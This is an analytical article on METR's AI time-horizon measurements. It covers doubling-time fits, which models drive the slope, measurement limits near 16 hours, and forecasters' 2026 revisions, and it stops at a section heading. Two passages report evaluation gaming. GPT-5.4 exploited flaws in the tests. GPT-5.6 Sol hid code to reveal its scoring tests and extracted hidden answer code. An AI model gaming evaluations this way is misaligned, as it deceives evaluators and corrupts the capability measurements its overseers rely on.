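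Because the two suites share most of their tasks, chance is less likely to produce a 34-day gap between their estimates. The intervals correspond to standard errors of about 21 and 14 days. If the suites had no tasks in common, the standard error of the difference would be about 25 days, and a 34-day gap would be unremarkable. If every task counts equally, the 155 shared tasks imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the estimates (155/√(170 × 228)). The standard error of the difference then falls to about 13 days, or 18 days if the 53 updated tasks count as new, and the gap is 1.9 to 2.6 times the standard error. This rough calculation ignores task families and the small differences in models and software, but it favors METR's interpretation over pure chance.

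If METR is right, doubling times of 165 and 131 days can both be accurate, each for its own mix of tasks. Neither mix is clearly more representative of software work in general. In its March note, METR named the mix of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

### Estimated times on the longest tasks

The 26 long tasks without human times rely on estimates, which could also distort the slope. METR compared estimates with later timings of the same tasks and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were somewhat better, with 80% within a factor of three. Because the longest recorded times tend to be too long, errors this large would inflate the horizons of the best models.

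As a check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by 10 to 15%, or about a fifth of a doubling. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on the new suite, so a correction of this size would lengthen the doubling time by only about 3%. The check doesn't address wrong estimates under eight hours, such as an estimate of six hours for a two-hour task.

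A week before the release, METR had argued that even errors related to task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000. This argument is good for the long-run trend but weaker for the trend since 2023, in which horizons grew only about ninetyfold. If METR has overstated the length of five-hour tasks by 50% relative to tasks of a few minutes, correcting the error would remove about 0.6 doublings, which is 4% of the growth since GPT-2 but 9% of the growth since GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 would then rise from 131 days to roughly 144.

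## Which model releases set the fitted slope

METR used 228 tasks and thousands of runs for its January 2026 estimate of a 131-day doubling time, but fitted the trend line to only eleven models. GPT-4 affects the result far more than any other model, and without it the estimate would be a little over 100 days. The six-year trend similarly depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons are all under a minute.

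### Only record-setters enter the line

METR fits its trend line to the models that had a longer horizon than every model measured before them. Poleg calls this a running maximum in *The Task Horizon*. By METR's count, 17 of the 33 models measured on the old suite qualify, as do 11 of the 14 on the new suite.

*AI Doubling Rate*, a page that reproduces METR's old-suite data, lists exact release dates, and applying the rule to its table also gives 17 models. Some held the record only briefly. Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025 with a horizon of 114 minutes, compared with 109 for Grok 4, and GPT-5 overtook it two days later. The November 2023 GPT-4 update held the record for six months, but it and Opus 4.1 each count as one point in the fit. On the new suite, Opus 4.1 has a shorter horizon than o3, so it isn't included in the fit.

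The margins can also be tiny. On the new suite, the GPT-4 update has a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the original GPT-4, and the confidence interval for each runs from under two minutes to about seven.

Fitting the line only to record-setting models makes sense for tracking the best available AI, since small or cheap models would lower the line. But weaker releases add no points, so a period without new records appears only as a gap between points. METR used the old suite to measure three models released between the GPT-4 update and GPT-4o, and none set a record.

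The rule also tends to select models whose horizons METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes a record more likely. This could make growth look slightly too fast, since METR has measured far more models from 2025 than from the early years, and the highest measurement in a large group is more likely to be an overestimate. The effect is probably small, because the models share most measurement errors.

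### How one point can tilt a line

In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where xᵢ is a model's release date in days, x̄ is the average release date, and yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of the model's horizon. The formula multiplies each yᵢ by the model's distance from the average date. A model released close to that date hardly affects the slope, however long its horizon. A model's share of the sum in the denominator is a convenient measure of its leverage.

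The average release date of the eleven models behind the March 2025 estimate is 20 May 2023. The denominator of the fitted slope is the sum of the squared distances between each model's release date and that average. GPT-2, released 1,556 days before the average date, accounts for 45% of the sum, GPT-3 for 22%, and GPT-3.5 for 3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest of the eleven, accounts for 8%.

GPT-2's horizon is 2.4 seconds in the unrounded data. If it were one second longer, the estimated doubling time would rise from 212 to 219 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the other end of the trend, would need its horizon to fall from 56 minutes to 24 to raise the estimate by the same amount.

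GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone give nearly the same doubling time as the full fit. They were released 2,202 days apart, and the horizon doubled 10.5 times between them, or once every 211 days. If GPT-2's horizon is rounded to two seconds, as METR usually reports it, the doubling time is 205 days.

### Removing one model at a time

The table shows how each estimated doubling time changes when the earliest or latest model is left out of the fit. The old-suite rows use the horizons and dates in *AI Doubling Rate*, and the last row uses METR's January horizons, some rounded to the minute. Fits to all the models reproduce METR's published doubling times of 212, 196 and 165 days, and come within a day of its 131-day estimate.

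| Models in the fit | Number | All models | Without the earliest | Without the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite, GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 212 days | 202 | 215 |
| Old suite, GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 196 days | 184 | 199 |
| Old suite, GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 210 days | 162 | 227 |
| Old suite, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 165 days | 144 | 172 |
| New suite, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 130 days | 103 | 134 |

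The six-year estimates are stable. Removing any single model from the first fit gives a doubling time between 202 and 216 days. GPT-2 has very high leverage, meaning it could move the fitted line a lot, but removing it changes little because it lies close to the line through the other models.

The estimates that start with GPT-4 are much less stable. On the new suite, removing GPT-4 cuts the doubling time by about a fifth, while removing any other model leaves it between 130 and 135 days. GPT-4 came out about a year and a half before the average release date in that series and accounts for 40% of the denominator in the slope formula. Its horizon is also 2.7 times the fitted value for March 2023.

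The closest published check on which releases set the slope comes from the revised paper by Kwa and colleagues. They resampled the models but did not say which ones mattered most.

The same calculation does not reproduce METR's old-suite doubling time for the period since 2024. It gives about 132 days for the record-setting models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, but METR reported 109. On the new suite, it gives about 95 days, and METR reported 89. METR may have used a different set of models. Until someone explains the difference, the fall from 109 to 89 days is weak evidence of how much the new tasks changed the recent slope.

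### What GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 contribute

In March 2025, these three models hardly affected the estimate itself. Without them, the doubling time was 210 days instead of 212. Growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 alone also works out at 210 days per doubling. On that data, the average pace after GPT-4 was the same as the pace before it.

The three early models made the estimated doubling time much more certain. Including them makes the denominator of the slope formula 14 times as large, so the same scatter around the line produces only about a quarter of the error in the slope. When METR added o3, the estimate fell from 212 to 207 days, whereas it would have fallen from 210 to 189 without the early models.

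By November 2025, including the early models raised the estimated doubling time on the old suite from 165 days to 196. Models released from April to November 2025 had steepened the recent part of the trend, but the three data points from 2019 to 2022 made the six-year line less steep. The early models help to estimate a constant growth rate, but if the rate has changed, including them only delays detection of the change.

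The horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also uncertain, despite their influence on the slope. OpenAI had withdrawn both models before METR ran its tests, so Kwa and colleagues substituted davinci-002 for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI advertised these as performing equally well. They plotted the results at the original models' release dates, May 2020 and March 2022. If the replacements were better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and the true growth since then was faster than the fitted slope shows.

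Guessing could have the same effect. Some SWAA questions are multiple-choice, and a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, but METR's curve assumes that a model with no ability always fails. GPT-2 got 40% of the SWAA questions right, so correct guesses may make up a sizable part of its score. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results.

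Human times are also hard to measure precisely at this scale, since a one-second delay in choosing an answer makes a two-second task 50% longer. METR staff did each multiple-choice question four times and each fill-in question three times. If all the SWAA times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve the horizons of the three early models and lower the March 2025 estimate of the doubling time from 212 to 189 days. If the times were too short by the same factor, the estimate would rise to 242 days. That range is about two thirds as wide as METR's confidence interval of roughly 170 to 250 days.

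### The flat year after GPT-4

On the new suite, the horizon barely changed in the year after GPT-4, and was only about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The 80% horizon fell from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to 29 seconds for Claude 3 Opus. The slope of a trend depends heavily on whether it includes that year.

The table shows the doubling time between each of six models and Claude Opus 4.5, calculated only from the two models' horizons and release dates. METR's March correction lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth, which would lengthen the first doubling time in the table by at most eight days.

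| First model | Released | Horizon | Days to Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 986 | 6.5 | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (update) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 749 | 6.5 | 116 days |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | 630 | 6.3 | 100 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 560 | 6.0 | 93 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11 minutes | 522 | 4.9 | 107 days |
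| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 354 | 3.1 | 115 days |

The first and third rows differ by only a fifth of a doubling in horizon growth, but by almost a year in time span. Starting with Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 therefore cuts the doubling time by a third. The 80% horizons show a similar drop, from 162 days per doubling when starting with GPT-4 to 98 days when starting with Claude 3 Opus.

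Both starting points can distort the growth rate. A series that starts with GPT-4 includes the lull but leaves out the jump from GPT-3.5, so growth looks too slow. On the old suite, that jump took the horizon from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes in exactly a year, a doubling every 115 days. A series that starts in spring 2024, just after the lull, makes growth look too fast. Starting with GPT-3.5 includes both the jump and the lull, and gives a doubling every 152 days up to Opus 4.5 on the old suite. However, GPT-3.5's horizon lies in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where METR can't measure it well.

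Fits that start later, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1, avoid most of this problem. In those fits, the horizon doubled every 107 to 115 days, much faster than the old seven-month pace. So the evidence of faster growth doesn't come only from starting just after the flat year. These series are short, though, so an error in one horizon has a large effect. If o1's true horizon were 50% longer, the last figure in the table would be 142 days.

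The time-horizon scale is another difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that an increase from 4 to 15 minutes may be a very small step in ability, because tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. That range covers most of the increase from Claude 3 Opus to o1-preview, whose horizon was 19 minutes. If a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen the horizon there, a year in which the horizon stayed at about four minutes suggests that models hardly improved on these tasks. The rapid growth that followed may overstate how much they improved in the spring and summer of 2024.

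Independent refits of METR's data show the same feature. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates task difficulty and model ability together, instead of fitting each model's horizon and then the trend. Assuming steady exponential growth, it finds a doubling time of 4.3 months on the new suite (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1 months), very close to METR's result. Adding the earlier models reveals a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which a single smooth trend fits poorly.

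korenblit then fitted a line with one bend and placed the bend in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14. That is nearly an eightfold increase, far more than the difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. The flat year probably explains most of it, because growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was only about half as fast as it has been since early 2024.

People have also quoted METR's figures for periods other than the ones METR gave. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put growth at tenfold a year, gave a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's table gives the four-month figure for models since 2023 and the three-month figure for models since 2024. The four record-setting models of 2025 on the new suite give a doubling time of about 120 days, so the three-month figure isn't a measurement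 of the pace in 2025.

### Two releases five days apart

The choice of last model can affect the fitted slope as much as the choice of first model, at least over short periods. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025. METR's January table lists their horizons on the old suite as 173 and 289 minutes, compared with 94 minutes for o3 in April.

| From o3 to | Old suite, 50% horizon | New suite, 50% horizon | New suite, 80% horizon |
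|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 247 days | 224 days | 281 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 137 days | 158 days | 275 days |

Measured from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, growth was slower than the original seven-month doubling trend. Measured from o3 to the other November model, released five days later, the time horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The estimates differ because of the choice of endpoint. Both models came out only about seven months after o3, and over such a short period the difference between two models can easily outweigh the trend.

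The full fits are much steadier. In the old-suite trend since 2023, adding Opus 4.5 shortens the doubling time from 172 to 165 days. The estimates also changed little after later releases. Poleg quotes METR's fits with data up to April 2026 as giving doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, compared with 196 and 131 in January. The April figures also include the March correction, so they don't isolate the effect of the new models.

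In the last column, the two November releases have nearly the same 80% horizons on the new suite, 41 and 42 minutes, so the gap between them seems to depend partly on the success threshold. Opus 4.5 stands out only at 50%. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* argued from the 80% plot that rapid growth ended with o3 and that the trend then returned to its earlier slope at a higher level. A doubling time of about 275 days from o3 to Opus 4.5 fits that description, but this comparison also rests on two models. Another commenter preferred to wait for more data because the 50% plot showed no such clear slowdown.

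### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR's bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs, but not models. Its interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 therefore doesn't account for how much the estimate might have varied if laboratories had released different models, or the same models at different times.

The models' scatter around the line gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. The standard formula for the error of a regression slope treats each model's distance from the line as independent noise. For the eleven models behind the March 2025 estimate, it gives a 95% interval of about 192 to 238 days. That is narrower than METR's interval, so leaving out this source of uncertainty did little harm to that estimate.

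For the new-suite trend since 2023, the same formula gives a doubling time of about 103 to 175 days, a wider range than METR's interval. If the two sources of error are independent, combining them widens the range to roughly 100 to 190 days. At the upper end, growth since 2023 would be barely faster than the six-year average.

The formula's assumption is doubtful here because the distances from the line follow a pattern. GPT-4 is well above the line, the models from late 2023 to October 2024 are all below it, and those from o3 onward are above it again. A bend in the trend would produce this pattern. The wide range may therefore mean that a single straight line fits the period poorly, and it should not count as evidence that growth stayed slow.

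Resampling the models would show how much the fitted slope depends on GPT-4. Drawing eleven models at random from the eleven, with replacement, leaves GPT-4 out of about 35% of samples. Those samples would give doubling times clustered around 100 days, while samples that include GPT-4 twice would give longer doubling times than the full set.

METR also calculates its intervals for a fixed starting date, so they don't include the effect of choosing a different one. On the new suite, the 89-day estimate for the trend since 2024 is outside the interval for the trend since 2023. METR reports the two separately, but anyone who quotes only one figure with its interval understates how much the result depends on the starting date.

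### Missing models and uncertain dates

METR warns that its measurements are not a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, prioritizes models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes skips releases. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a published time horizon.

If a model that would have set a record is missing, the line lacks a point, and a later model with a shorter horizon than the missing one may be included even though it was never the best available. A missing model matters most at either end of the series. Before GPT-4, the series consists of three models in four years, all from OpenAI, so a stronger model from another laboratory in that period could have changed the six-year slope noticeably.

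Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its laboratory first publicly announced it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but METR's data dates it to April 2025, when it became available. If o3 were dated 20 December 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would no longer have set a record and would drop out of the fitted line. The new-suite estimate of the doubling time since 2023 would change by less than a day, but the doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 would rise from 158 days to 242. METR tested the later version of o3, which is a reason to keep the April date.

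Laboratories also finish models some time before they release them. This delay affects the slope only if it changes over time, because a constant delay moves the whole line sideways. Suppose GPT-4 was finished seven months before its release and Opus 4.5 two months before. They would then have been finished five months further apart than they were released, and the doubling time would rise from 151 to about 175 days. If laboratories instead now hold models back for longer than they used to, progress inside the companies is faster than METR's graph suggests.

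Kwa and colleagues found that using estimated training dates made little difference to the six-year trend. A shift of a few months is small compared with six years, but it could matter much more for a trend that covers only one or two. People outside the companies mostly have to guess when models were finished.

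## February to August 2026: the newest models outgrow the tasks

On 20 February 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier, at about 14.5 hours. METR had published the previous record, 6 hours 34 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 16 days before. Aigazine reported a 95% confidence interval of six to nearly 98 hours. The range was so wide because TH1.1, the task suite METR had introduced in January, had few tasks left that the best models failed. None of its tasks takes people more than 30 hours.

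The table shows METR's main results from February to June. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the ones METR first reported, before a correction in March that lowered most of the recent horizons.

| Model | Result published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
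| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February | 14.5 hours, corrected to 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 April | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 April | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 11.3 hours, not considered robust | – |

### A fitting mistake that lengthened the longest horizons

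On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves, which lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

The mistake was in the regularization, the penalty on steep curves. METR had meant to estimate each agent's h and β by maximum likelihood alone. Its code instead maximized

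10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the results. The second term rewards a small β, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat. METR has since raised the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

Flattening a curve moves its 50% point toward longer or shorter tasks, depending on whether most of the tasks are below or above the model's horizon. Most of the suite is easy for a strong model, so its curve has to match high success rates on tasks of up to a few hours, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model most tasks are too hard, so the curve has to match low success rates, and flattening it moves the 50% point toward shorter tasks. Models in between have plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons, so the mistake changed their results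 less.

Opus 4.6's figures show how much a small error in the slope, β, can change a long 50% horizon. The model's corrected 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. If the 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes and β fell to 0.55, the 50% horizon would rise from about 12 hours to 14.5. The actual change was a little different because the penalty also lowered 80% horizons.

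The correction slightly lengthened the estimated doubling time. A least-squares line through the record-setting models since GPT-4, with Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, gives about 123 days, the figure that circulated before the correction. With corrected horizons and data up to April, METR's fit gives the 129 days that Poleg quotes. Neither of the models that METR added in April set a record, so the correction probably explains most of the six-day difference. Estimated yearly growth fell from about 7.8-fold to 7.1-fold.

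Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon alone would have lengthened the doubling time by only about a day. The rest of the increase presumably came from smaller changes to the other models, since the correction lowered recent horizons and raised the earliest ones. January's estimate of 131 days had the same mistake, so correcting it would make it somewhat longer too. The pace since 2023 had therefore picked up slightly more than comparing 131 with 129 days suggests.

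### How much of the jump came from a few tasks

About 15% of the suite is public, including all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every run of a task to turn GPT-2 into a chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. The success rate on repairing a scrambled language model also rose from 50% to 100% between the two models.

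Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimization tasks. But these few tasks largely determine how fast growth looks over that winter. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out 73 days before Opus 4.6. If the newer model's horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time between them is 58 days. If it is 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time is about 140 days, slightly slower than the trend since 2023.

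Failures on very easy tasks also raised Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a short task, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve.

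METR also tried giving every model the same slope. Of the alternatives tested, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours. Adjusting the standard curve for noise in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers that adjustment very uncertain.

Most of these changes shorten Opus 4.6's horizon and affect older models less, so they would make recent growth look slower. But halving Opus 4.6's horizon would lengthen the doubling time for the trend since 2023 by only about five days, because the model is one of about 15 points on that trend line.

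### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The two models that METR added in April had 50% horizons about half as long as Opus 4.6's, roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December. Neither set a record, so neither was included in the fit. On their own, they would suggest a pause in growth.

At 80% the order changes, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes ahead of Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes and the longest METR had measured by then. Gemini's 50% horizon is only about four times its 80% horizon, so its success rate falls much more steeply than Opus 4.6's as tasks get longer. gentic.news reported an interval of 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes for Gemini's 80% horizon. The top of that range is three times the bottom, compared with more than twelve times for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The suite still had enough tasks of an hour or two to measure an 80% horizon reasonably well.

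GPT-5.4's measured time horizon depends on how cheating is counted. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that counting those runs as successes would raise the horizon from 5.7 hours to about 13. At about 13 hours, the model would have set a new record instead of falling well short of one.

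### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for a limited period in March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected companies. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate of the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR added the model to its page on 8 May, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

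An interval becomes lopsided near this limit because so few failures are left. If ten tasks each take people eight hours and the agent's β is 1, the horizon on the success curve is eight hours times the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Tasks solved out of ten | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours |
| 9 | 72 hours |
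| 10 | no upper limit |

For an agent that solves five tasks, one success more or fewer changes the horizon by a factor of 1.5. For an agent that solves nine tasks, one fewer success cuts the horizon to 32 hours, while one more would leave no evidence that the horizon is finite. METR's bootstrap has the same problem because some of its random samples leave out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, and the horizon fitted to those samples is far longer than the longest task. Samples that include the failed tasks twice lower the horizon much less than these samples raise it.

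The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.5 times its estimated horizon, and the bottom is less than half the estimate. Mythos Preview is stronger but has a narrower interval, probably because its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When the curve is flat, a small change in success rates moves the 50% point a long way. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would be about five times Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, compared with ten times for Opus 4.6, which suggests that Mythos Preview's curve is steeper.

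The Decoder quotes METR as saying that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that measurements in this range are not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation. A rough refit of the trend since 2023 shows what that means for the slope:

- If Mythos Preview's horizon is exactly 16 hours, adding it shortens the doubling time by about three days.
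- At 55 hours, the doubling time falls by about ten days.
- At 8.5 hours, it hardly changes, because the trend line had itself reached about nine hours by April.

The Mythos Preview data point makes a marked slowdown in the multi-year trend less likely, but it is little help in estimating the pace in early 2026. The model came out 61 days after Opus 4.6. Growth from 12 to 16 hours in that time would mean doubling every 147 days, and growth from 12 to 55 hours would mean doubling every 28 days. At the bottom of the interval, the horizon would not have grown. Recording "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 also biases the slope downward if the true horizon is longer, and the bias grows with every later model recorded at the same limit.

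The 80% horizons take longer to reach the limit. They rose from 24 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview a year later, doubling about every 120 days. The o3 figure predates the March correction, which generally raised 80% horizons, so the true pace was probably a little slower.

The missing time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 made the recent pace of growth even harder to judge. METR publishes only estimates it can defend. Near the limit of what its tasks can measure, that rule tends to exclude the strongest models, whose horizons would determine the slope of the recent trend.

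### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

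| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

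The standard estimate is just below Opus 4.6's horizon, so METR's rule would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol from the trend line. The 71-hour estimate would put it far above every earlier model. Neither way of treating cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do.

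METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model's risks, but because the conclusion assumes the trend, it can't also be evidence for it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review.

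### Forecasters adopt a shorter doubling time

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up. On 5 March she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure the horizon by then.

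Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally and put more weight on how many long tasks it solved. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She argued that after ten more months of progress, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Agents had also produced a C compiler and ported a large game, both very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

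Her January median required the horizon to double about every six months after Opus 4.5. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling about every three and a half months. That is slightly faster than METR's fit of 129 days per doubling, which would bring the horizon to about 70 hours by then. Most of her revision therefore amounts to accepting that the trend since 2023 would continue from a higher starting point.

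Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning for such long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. If agents can divide the project and do the pieces, their horizons, measured in hours of one person's work, could rise sharply without a matching increase in the difficulty of the steps they can do. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring very long tasks by how long a large team would need.

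The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar revision a month later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5. They give three reasons: the trend on METR's new suite was faster than on the old one, the newest models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, and they had studied the existing data points more closely. Only the second reason is evidence from new models; the other two are changes in how past progress is measured or interpreted.

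The forecasters moved their median dates for an "Automated Coder" more than a year earlier. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides revising his doubling time, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings his date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace.

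METR's own staff urged caution about the Opus 4.6 estimate. In January, one of its main time-horizon researchers had already written in METR's note on limitations that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein on Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

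Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact. This is fair for the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But even with a time horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have been slightly above the trend line since 2023, and the fitted doubling time is close to four to four and a half months with or without it. The noise is therefore less of a problem for the forecasters than for anyone who inferred a doubling time of two months from the winter's releases.

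METR could not quickly fix the problem by adding harder tasks. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt it. METR did not publish an estimate from a suite of much longer tasks until November.

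## Autumn 2026: one line, two lines or a steepening curve

There are three common ways to describe the growth in METR's time horizons. It may be a single exponential, with a constant doubling time and some scatter. It may be two exponentials, a slower one until around 2024 and a faster one since. Or it may be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. All three curves pass close to the measured horizons, but they give very different horizons when extended a few years.

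### What each shape predicts

On a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against release date, a single exponential is a straight line, which needs two numbers, a height and a slope. Two joined exponentials need four: a height, two slopes and the date of the breakpoint. The simplest superexponential curve is a quadratic, which needs three:

log₂ h = a + b × t + c × t²

Here t is the time since the start of the series. If c is zero, the curve is a straight line, and if c is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

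If the trend is two exponentials, time horizons should keep doubling steadily at the faster rate for as long as whatever caused the speed-up continues. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several curves to METR's data as of early 2026. The table shows when each curve would reach a 50% horizon of one month of human work and one of 125 years, a level associated with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. The ranges are 95% intervals.

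| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months at the lower level and by about two and a half years at the higher one. An S-shaped curve fitted the past about as well as these three, but it almost never reached a time horizon of one month.

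### Why a dozen models cannot settle it

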